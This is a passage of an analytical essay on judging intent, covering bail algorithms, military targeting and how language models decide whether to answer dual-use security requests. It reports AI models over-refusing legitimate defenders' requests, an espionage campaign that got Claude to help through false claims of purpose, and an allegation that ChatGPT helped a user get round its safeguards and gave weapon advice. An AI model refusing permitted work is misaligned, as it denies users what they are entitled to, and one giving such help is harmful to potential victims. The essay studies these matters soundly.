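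Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this in a 2018 study of New York City by comparing lenient and strict judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases, and the lenient one releases 900 people while the strict one releases 800. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and have the algorithm jail the 100 it rates riskiest. The lenient judge released the other 800, so their behaviour is on record. If 100 of them missed court, compared with 130 of the strict judge's 800, the algorithm chose better at the same release rate.

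This method can show what would happen if an algorithm jailed some of the people whom lenient judges release, but not what would happen if it released people whom every judge jails. For those people, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate outcomes from released defendants with similar files and then check how much their results depended on the estimates.

In simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" in the main analysis meant failing to appear in court. A second algorithm, trained to imitate the judges from the file alone, chose better than the judges themselves. The information judges got only in the courtroom seems, on balance, to have made their predictions worse.

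### The one judge in ten

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied whether judges who have seen an algorithm's recommendation can improve on it. The judges, in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation, and details that the algorithm didn't use, such as a full description of the charges.

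A judge can override a recommendation for two reasons. She may think the algorithm has misjudged the person, or she may simply prefer to release more or fewer people. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

effect of overriding = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had chosen the same number

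Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested for a new crime. A positive result means the judge's own judgement made things worse. The second rate again involves people the judge jailed, so the researchers estimated it from the other judges' cases. Suppose that among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see 10% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 11%. Extending the line gives an estimate of about 12% for a judge who released everyone. Without some method of this kind, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumes about the jailed defendants.

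An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. On average, overriding raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges could have had a lower misconduct rate by choosing their overrides at random.

The good and bad judges were similar in age, politics and experience, though the good ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the algorithm's variables in much the same way and overrode it about as often. They seem to differ in how they used the extra information. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors, including race.

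The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors that predicted more. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they were more likely to jail the next low-risk defendants, who had no connection to it. Such cases did not affect the machine's predictions about later defendants. Angelova and colleagues describe their evidence on these mechanisms as suggestive, which seems right, since a survey records what judges think they consider, and that may differ from what actually influences them.

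This supports a narrower version of the fourth premise. Some people with access to context do judge better, because they recognise relevant facts that aren't on the list. But a policy has to work with the existing judges, and in this city, letting none of them override the algorithm would have led to better results on average than letting all of them do so.

None of these studies measured whether judges know what defendants intend. A defendant may mean to come to court and miss the bus, or plan to flee and never manage to leave town. Whether someone is arrested also depends on where the police are. The studies show that formulas often predict conduct better than people do. That would be evidence about how well people judge intent only if those who predict conduct well also judge intent well, and nobody has shown that they do.

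### Eight hours over Kabul

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 was based on a judgement about intent, which people made after watching their target for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. The military had received intelligence warnings of another attack, possibly with a white Toyota Corolla. A strike team followed one around the city and fired a missile at it in the courtyard of a family home, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

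The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. *The New York Times* reconstructed his day from interviews and from security camera footage at his office:

| What the military saw | What it inferred | What was probably happening |
|---|---|---|
| A man driving from place to place and picking up passengers | Contact with a terrorist cell | An aid worker running errands and giving colleagues a lift |
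| Men loading heavy containers into the car | Explosives | Ahmadi taking water home |
| A second blast after the missile hit | Explosives in the car | A gas or fuel tank igniting |

General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous", but the military admitted its mistake on 17 September. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, later found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said also reported that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but that the child was easy to miss.

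The watchers had some context, since they knew about the bombing, the warnings and the car's route. But they also knew from the warning what to look for, and each errand then seemed to confirm it. Suppose the initial probability that a particular Corolla carried a bomb was 1 in 1,000, and the team treated each of ten observations as twice as likely from a bomber as from anyone else. Together, the observations would raise the probability to about 50%. But if an aid worker makes such stops and loads such containers as often as a bomber does, the observations provide no evidence of a bomb, and the probability is still 1 in 1,000 after eight hours.

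Watching the driver for longer would have shown the team more errands. The team needed a different kind of fact, such as who employed him or what was in the containers. His colleagues knew both, and the camera at his office had recorded him filling the containers from a hose. A defender of contextual judgement can fairly reply that the team never had the relevant context, so the case doesn't test what people do with it. But that reply limits the claim that people judge intent better to cases where they have the context. A person watching a drone's video feed may have no better access to context than software analysing the same feed, and fear of the next bomb also affects his judgement.

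### Does a human check repair the machine's list?

Armies and agencies often answer the objection by having a person approve what the machine proposes. The reviewers at the Baltimore County school were right, but experiments suggest that people sometimes defer to a machine when they shouldn't, a mistake psychologists call automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

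*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.

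People with the least background in AI changed their answer after an AI's advice about 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who had done well in the practice rounds were also less likely to change their answer after the advice.

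However, changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who performs that badly and hears that the adviser is well trained has good reason to take the advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when people defer to a machine than of when they defer too much.

A newer experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), looked at wrong advice separately. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. When the AI was wrong in an easy round, where participants could check the answer themselves, the public switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18% of the time and the cadets 8%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser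 was well tested as when it wasn't, whether it was a human or an AI.

This is encouraging for armies, but there are reasons for caution. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots made AI familiar, while the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the public's 52%, although the estimates adjust for that difference. They were earning a tiny amount of course credit, and no lives were at stake. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the result, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

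They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds analysed, and call this algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The cadets played 2,360 rounds, half of them easy, and received AI advice in 44%, which makes about 519 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the same correct answer as the AI and had nothing to change.

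Reviewers may miss more of a machine's errors when the machine is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a machine lists 1,000 people as fighters and is wrong about 100. A reviewer who would spot 80% of the errors by examining every case would leave 20 on the list. If he comes to trust the machine and examines only half the cases, he leaves 60. In either case he sees only the people on the list, so he can't find any fighters the machine missed.

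Reviewers also respond to who will take the blame. Albright studied bail hearings in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that adding a recommendation changed what judges did even where the algorithm's prediction stayed the same, so they had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright argues that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for a judge, who can point to it if the defendant goes on to commit a crime. An officer who approves a target from a machine's list may feel protected in the same way, but that protection would favour killing the person.

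### Lavender

The most disturbing account of such approvals comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* quoted six Israeli intelligence officers on a system called Lavender. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The report mentions variables such as being in a messaging group with a known militant, or often changing phones and addresses, which people displaced by war also do.

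The officers said the army knew from a sample check that about 10% of the people marked had been marked by mistake. Some said they spent around 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If so, the 20-second check could catch an error only when the machine had marked a woman, and it would miss men such as policemen, aid workers or cousins who had a similar pattern of calls.

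All six officers were anonymous, and outsiders have had no access to the system to test their claims. The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine each target. The two accounts may differ partly in wording, since a database that ranks people and a system that identifies them could produce the same list, but they contradict each other on how carefully people checked it.

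In a footnote that relies on a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues say the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. This shifts responsibility to the commanders but doesn't make the targets any safer, because if commanders accept a low threshold, a reviewer can follow the procedure perfectly and still approve a strike on the wrong man.

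The evidence is too weak to say how often human review failed in Gaza. But the dispute does show that to assess any such review, one would need to know how long it takes, what information the reviewer has that the machine lacked, and how many of the machine's proposals the reviewer rejects.

### Would a machine without fear do better?

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, bases much of his case for military robots on how badly soldiers behave. Like Schmitt and Thurnher, he argues that a robot could hold its fire because it has no life to protect. It could also move closer to look, and it feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It can combine information from many sensors quickly, and it might report crimes that soldiers would cover up for their friends. Arkin also cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that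 they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating them.

He also believes that robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit what they see to the story they expect. The standard example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The Kabul strike looks like another example, although the people watching that car were in no danger.

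Arkin offers this as a hypothesis about robots that engineers might one day build. The survey and the airliner are good evidence that soldiers fall short, but they don't show how often a robot would. Machines don't feel fear, but their designers can build mistaken assumptions into them. The Patriot computer mistook the Tornado for a missile using criteria that its designers had made too broad.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that the proper comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones, for a particular task in a particular place, rather than between "the machine" and "the soldier" in general. Even a rifle has no single reliability. It jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often when a marine keeps the sand out. Similarly, an anti-radiation missile that homes in on the strongest radio source may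 work as designed and hit a civilian transmitter because somebody fired it where civilians were transmitting, a mistake the article blames on the user.

The article uses this argument against critics who call autonomous weapons unreliable in general, but it works equally well against a general claim that robots would be more humane. Arkin's robot might do better than frightened conscripts at a checkpoint and worse than an experienced patrol that knows the village. Its performance might also depend on its crew, who have to decide where to send it, keep its sensors working and notice when the enemy is jamming it.

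The comparison could become so specific that no evidence could settle it, but armies could run trials for a given weapon, crew and type of terrain, and give soldiers the same scenes to judge as the weapon. The trials would have to include the soldiers' fear somehow, because the robot's lack of fear is the main advantage Arkin claims for it, and a soldier who knows he is in a trial isn't afraid of dying.

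### When does extra context help?

As with the unanswered questionnaires in Michigan, an extra fact is useful only if it is more common among people with one intent than among people with another. In the fence example, the classifier gave a courier in a hurry a 0.6 probability of being a threat. Suppose the guard learns something a camera could not show, that the guardhouse has just phoned the man and told him to hurry. If 90% of couriers who run at the fence have had such a call, but only 1% of attackers have, the probability that he is a threat falls below 2%.

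Now suppose instead that the guard notices the man looks nervous. If 60% of attackers and 50% of couriers look nervous, the probability that the man is an attacker should rise only from 60% to about 64%. But if the guard believes that nervousness is ten times as common among attackers as among couriers, he will put the probability at 94%. That is above a threshold of 90%, so he may shoot, which he would not have done without the extra information.

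It seems that the good bail judges found facts more like the phone call, while the other judges found facts more like the nervousness. Facts like the phone call tend to be specific and are often checkable, such as who a man works for, what is in a container, or whether a defendant is ill. Impressions of character are harder to check, as are observations people collect after making up their minds.

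People also need to find out when they were wrong, and these jobs make that difficult. A judge who jails a harmless defendant never learns that he would have come to court on time. The strike team in Kabul learned who Ahmadi was largely because journalists went to his house and office. A guard who phones the guardhouse will know within a minute whether the nervous man was a courier, but if he shoots first, he may go on believing that nervous men are attackers.

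## Do AI systems that take in context escape the problem?

A guard who phones the guardhouse is using a fact that nobody listed beforehand. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can use such facts too. Its input is text, and often pictures, so anyone who knows about the phone call can describe it in a sentence. The model doesn't need a variable for phone calls, as the fence classifier would have, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text how facts of many kinds relate to one another, including what it usually means when a man runs after someone has told him to hurry.

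This weakens the objection's second premise, that the system can use only its variables. The premise is still true in a narrow sense, because the model works only from the information it is given, but nobody has fixed a short list of relevant facts in advance.

A model at the fence could still misjudge the running man. Its input might leave out the call, the model might ignore the call or draw the wrong conclusion from it, or the man might be an attacker who invented the call. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes with the information it has. But it can make up for missing information only if it can ask questions or look things up, and it can detect a lie only if something else in its input conflicts with the lie.

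### Mouldy crisps and a hidden snake

Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend "theory of mind". They often test children with a story in which someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and ask where the owner will look for it. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that OpenAI's models solved many such problems. Tomer Ullman replied that small changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent, could make a model fail. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on several kinds of test but had trouble recognising a faux pas.

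Newer models can largely solve the basic problem. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned almost 100% probability to the container where a character wrongly believed an object was, and none to the container that held it. The older GPT-4o assigned the right answer a probability of only 43% in one condition.

A guard needs more than this. He has to work out what someone with a given belief will do, and whether what they did was reasonable. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested these steps separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. One question asks whether Mary knows about the mould, and another whether she will pay or report it. A third states that she paid and asks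 whether that was reasonable. A revised version of the paper includes GPT-5:

| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 scored below that on the last kind, so its errors were systematic. It seems to have judged many characters by what the reader knows instead of what the characters know. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, though he had no way of knowing about the snake.

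The word "reasonable" is slightly ambiguous, since mouldy crisps are a bad purchase whatever Mary knew. But Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than the models do, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

At a checkpoint, the same mistake could get a driver killed. Suppose a model's input includes a checkpoint round a bend, and a driver comes round the bend without slowing down. The model might correctly answer "no" when asked whether the driver had seen the checkpoint sign, but still classify him as an attacker because people who know about a checkpoint slow down for it.

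A reminder can correct some of this. When Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer about what the character knew back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the reasonableness question rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, while GPT-4o's rose only to 42.2%. A general instruction to consider everyone's state of mind barely helped either model. Designers may therefore have to know which fact a model will overlook, which brings back part of the work of making a list of variables.

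In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked whether models lack the ability to apply such knowledge or have that ability but fail to use it. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%, and a little extra training on a solved question from the same story raised it to 69.7%, which suggests that much of the failure is fixable. But putting solved examples in the prompt instead improved the model's predictions while reducing its accuracy in judging reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the results don't settle which explanation is right.

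These scores also depend on how researchers run the test. The same Llama model got 54.6% of the reasonableness questions right in Gu and colleagues' experiment, about twice its unaided score in the later experiment. Saxena and colleagues tested only small models that anyone can download, and companies have released much stronger models than GPT-5 since August 2025. The results are good evidence that a model can state a belief correctly without using it, but they don't show how often the best current models do this.

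### Judging motives from pictures

A camera at a fence produces pictures rather than two-sentence stories. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 stories told in pictures and text, and asked about a character's motives as each story unfolded. In one, a woman called Debbie sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for a phone, and at that point curiosity is a plausible motive. Two pictures later the screen shows a family photograph, and the better answer is that she misses the people in it.

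Several motives could be correct at once, so Chung and colleagues scored both complete and partial matches. Gemini-3-Flash picked exactly the right set 35.7% of the time, and Grok-4.1-Fast 31.9%. Their partial-match scores were 53.7% and 55.0%. Grok did almost as well with text alone (54.0%) but much worse with pictures alone (37.0%). Most of the useful information came from the written account, whose writer had already interpreted the scene.

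However, the benchmark measures motive, and a soldier mostly needs to know intent. The correct answers are also annotators' judgements of fictional people's motives, which are sorted into psychological categories such as "esteem" and "belonging", so some of the model answers marked wrong may be reasonable interpretations.

Tests with video give similar results. The survey *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes a test based on short films, on which models did worse than people. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) notes that models perform significantly worse when they receive only video. None of these tests involves a person trying to hide an intention, which is what a guard worries about most.

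### The same question from a defender and an attacker

Language models already face this problem in the requests people send them. A programmer who wants to repair software and a criminal who wants to break into it may both ask a model to find weaknesses in the code. A vaccine researcher and someone planning to spread a disease may ask the same question about a virus. When the wording is identical, the requests lack the information that would distinguish the two people, such as who owns the software or what each person will do with the answer.

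People can add a sentence about their purpose, but it may be false. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in November 2025 that attackers in an espionage campaign had got Claude to help by claiming a legitimate purpose. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe two requests for the same actions with different introductions. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. They argue that nobody can reliably deduce a user's intent from the request alone.

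Distrusting such claims harms honest users. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system more secure, which is the defenders' main job.

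The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The overall refusal rate implies that only about one request in twenty contained such words, so they can't explain most of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues found that a numerical summary of a request's whole meaning predicted refusal much better than the presence of suspicious words did. The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled harmful ones overall. That is subtler than a list of banned words, but resemblance is still a proxy for intent, and defenders' requests can resemble harmful ones because defenders have to talk about attacks.

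The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were defenders or had permission, compared with 11.6% of requests from the others. When the researchers removed the statement and kept the task, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues call this a paradox. It was unfair to the students, but it may have been rational. Suppose 5% of the people who ask a certain question are attackers, and 60% of attackers claim to have permission, compared with 20% of defenders, who mostly don't think to mention it. A claim of permission then raises the probability that the user is an attacker from 5% to about 14%. If both groups made the claim equally often, it wouldn't change the probability. The competition can't show which case is closer to the truth, because no attackers were using the models.

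Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by its technical content rather than the user's stated purpose. They ask how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. The last question brings in something like a base rate. They concede that judging requests one at a time can miss harm that builds up over many requests that each look minor.

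### How often do models refuse harmless requests now?

Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024, so 12.2% isn't a current rate. Companies have published newer figures, but they measure different things. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, refused 0.23% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, or about one in 430. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%.

Models released in 2026 often come with separate classifiers that can block requests the model itself would have answered. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported very low refusal rates for the model itself in most harmless cases. But The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that, according to Anthropic, the safeguards around the model triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.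 That figure includes correct alarms. Still, if one session in 1,000 involved real misuse and the safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions, at least 97% of the alarms would be false.

The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the classifiers triggered on 42% of one benchmark for Fable 5 but only 5% for Opus 5, which came out in July. In September, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers for Fable 5.1 raised fewer false alarms than those for Fable 5 at its launch but more than those for Opus 5. Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. This is the trade-off in the threshold formula, where the system should refuse at a lower probability of bad intent if an attacker could do more harm with the answer. Anthropic found a similar trade-off when it tested another model, Sonnet 5, on cybersecurity. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably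 than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

These figures suggest that wrongful refusals are rare in ordinary use and much more common in security work. An average across all users would therefore understate how often security researchers are wrongly refused.

### Limiting the answer instead of guessing the intent

In August 2025, OpenAI changed what its models had to judge about a request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the company had trained earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent that the request implied. They compare two requests for the same information about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One sounds like a technical exercise, and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second.

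Under the new method, which OpenAI calls safe-completions, training focuses on what the answer contains. A model can answer fully, give only general information, or refuse and suggest a safer alternative. During training, other models score each answer between 0 and 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a general explanation might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the general explanation. OpenAI's policy now depends on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, not on whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing. Intent still counts if the user states it. Someone who writes that they want to blow up a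 building gets a refusal, even if they ask only for information that the policy would otherwise allow.

The general answer is useful because it adds a third option to the choice between acting and not acting. Suppose the costs of answering are:

| | If the user is an attacker | If the user is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 100 | 0 |
| General answer | 5 | 0.3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 |

With only the first and last options, the system should refuse when the probability of an attacker is above about 1%, so it has to determine whether each user's probability is above or below that threshold. With all three options, the general answer is best for any probability between about 0.3% and 12%, so the system can choose well even when its estimate is quite wrong.

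OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 requests from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5, trained with safe-completions, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. Human reviewers who were not given OpenAI's policy compared the two models' answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

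GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the method. Yuan and colleagues therefore also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The human reviewers rated 90% of the answers safe with the new method and 87% with the old one. This difference was smaller than the one between GPT-5 and o3, but the gain in helpfulness was about as large. The automatic graders rated the new method slightly less safe on malicious requests. The new models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, 14.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

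OpenAI developed the method, chose the tests and used its own models for much of the grading, so outside replication would make these results more convincing. But the idea is a serious answer to the third premise, because it lets a system work without a precise estimate of intent. It works when a general answer gives honest users most of what they need. A security tester who has to prove that a weakness is real needs the same details as an attacker. A gun at a fence has no obvious equivalent of a general answer, although a guard can shout a warning.

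### Checking who is asking

Companies have begun to ask those security testers for evidence that a criminal would find harder to supply. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published in February, gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could serve repair or attack. OpenAI therefore gives wider access to people whose identity it has checked, and in April it added further levels of access. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), users at the highest level could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, after some of OpenAI's partners complained that earlier models sometimes refused their questions.

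Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes checks that include a government identity document. OpenAI also requires individual members to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and their requests must concern systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI recommends its general model with trusted access for most defenders, and reserves the more permissive version for work such as testing whether an attack would succeed.

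These checks establish who somebody is, which the text of a request can't do. Identity doesn't establish intent, since an employee with a valid passport can still intend to rob his employer. But the checks make lying harder, because an attacker has to give his own name or steal someone else's, while an honest professional loses a little time, some money and some privacy. They therefore come close to meeting the earlier condition for a signal that is hard to fake, though they work less well for a student who can't afford the plan or a researcher who has good reasons to stay anonymous.

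Verification also depends on what the company can observe afterwards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may put limits on the more permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't keep, especially those who connect through another company's platform. In those cases OpenAI knows less about the user, the environment and the purpose of the request. A hospital's security team might have good reasons for not wanting OpenAI to keep its data, but look more suspicious as a result.

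Some honest users will also find out about the scheme too late. Anthropic has a similar programme, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently tried to respond to an attack on its systems with the ordinary version of Claude instead of applying for an exemption. This surprised thezvi, whose account is second-hand. An organisation under attack has little time to apply for anything, so verification helps most when defenders arrange it in advance.

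### The Tumbler Ridge account

Refusing a request is a mild response to suspected bad intent. In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to take a more serious step and report a user to the police. In February 2026, the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI's automated tools and human investigators identified the account, and the company banned it for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered a referral to the police but did not find the "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" that its threshold required. The company said it avoided reporting people too readily because of privacy and the distress an unannounced police visit can cause. UNN's *New details emerge in the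 Tumbler Ridge mass murder case* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees debated the case. Some of them saw signs of real violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

The employees had far more context than a camera or a benefits form provides, and they still disagreed. Writing about violence is weak evidence of a plan, since novelists and unhappy teenagers do it too. The police also knew something OpenAI didn't, but they didn't have the chats. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that officers had once removed guns from the user's home and later returned them, and that they knew about her mental health problems.

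Suppose a company bans 5,000 users a year for violent content, and two of them will go on to attack someone. If the company reports every banned user, the police receive 2,500 names for each attacker. Now suppose the police had previously removed guns from the homes of 50 of these users, including one of the two attackers. In that group, one in 50 will attack someone. Neither the company nor the police could identify this group without the other's information.

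The right threshold for a referral therefore depends on how the police respond. If an officer only checks the files, a false positive wastes a few minutes and intrudes slightly on someone's privacy, so the company could reasonably report many people, but it should report very few if armed officers go to every address. OpenAI seems to have set its threshold on the assumption that officers would visit. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called the decision "a missed opportunity", while the human rights lawyer Cynthia Khoo warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance wing of the police. Both concerns are reasonable. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's judgement was poor or its threshold too high.

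Later reports, if they are accurate, make the company's position harder to defend. In September 2026, the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were details of the user's conversations. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article alleges ChatGPT gave vivid answers about violence and helped the user get round its own safeguards, but doesn't describe its sources. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a further media report alleging that the chatbot gave advice about weapon accessories in the months before the shooting. These allegations concern the chatbot's answers as well as the referral. A model that limited its answers properly would have withheld that help whatever it inferred about the user.

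The ban also removed a source of information, because it ended the conversations on the account that OpenAI was watching. The user opened another account. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates alarm systems after murder suspect’s ChatGPT use* that OpenAI didn't discover this second account until the police had released the suspect's name. The company has since promised to improve its detection of such accounts and its procedures for contacting the police.

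## Under what conditions could such a decision be delegated?

The objection's premises don't hold equally for every system. A company that bans the wrong user can restore the account the next day, but nobody can take back a shot at the man by the fence. Designers can sometimes make a premise false by giving a machine only decisions in which intent hardly matters, letting it leave unclear cases to others, having it collect new evidence before it acts, or using it only where someone can correct its mistakes in time.

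### Targets whose intent hardly matters

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Intent hardly matters for such targets, and a tank is much more likely than a bus carrying soldiers to still be a lawful target when the weapon strikes.

The weapon can still mistake something else for a tank, as the Patriot computer mistook a Tornado for a missile. The number of such mistakes depends on where the weapon is and how long it operates, as well as on its classifier. If it attacks everything that matches its profile:

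expected wrong strikes = civilian objects encountered per hour × hours of operation × share that match the profile

Suppose 1% of civilian vehicles match a weapon's target profile. On a desert road with two civilian vehicles an hour, a weapon that runs for thirty minutes will hit an average of one civilian vehicle per hundred missions. At the edge of a town with 200 an hour, the same weapon running for twelve hours will hit an average of 24 per mission. A commander can estimate the traffic and set a time limit without understanding the classifier, so limits on traffic and time are easier to check than a claim about accuracy. But the traffic estimate may be wrong within half an hour if shelling in the next village sends families fleeing along a road that had been empty.

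Civilian agencies can restrict their systems in a similar way. A benefits agency can let software calculate an overpayment, which doesn't depend on what the claimant intended, and leave any finding of fraud to a person. The calculation can still be wrong, as it was when Michigan's computer averaged people's wages.

### Leaving a case undecided

At the fence described earlier, the system used the variables to sort 1,000 visitors into three groups, in which 1%, 20% and 90% of people were hostile. The best possible rule made 76 errors, 60 of them in the middle group of 300 people. If the system passed those 300 to a guard, it would make 16 errors among the other 700, an error rate of 2.3%.

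The 60 attackers would still be among the 300. The guard will find them only if he can learn something new, for example by phoning the guardhouse. If he has only the camera's picture, he faces the same irreducible error as the machine, and he will also be tempted to trust whatever it suggests.

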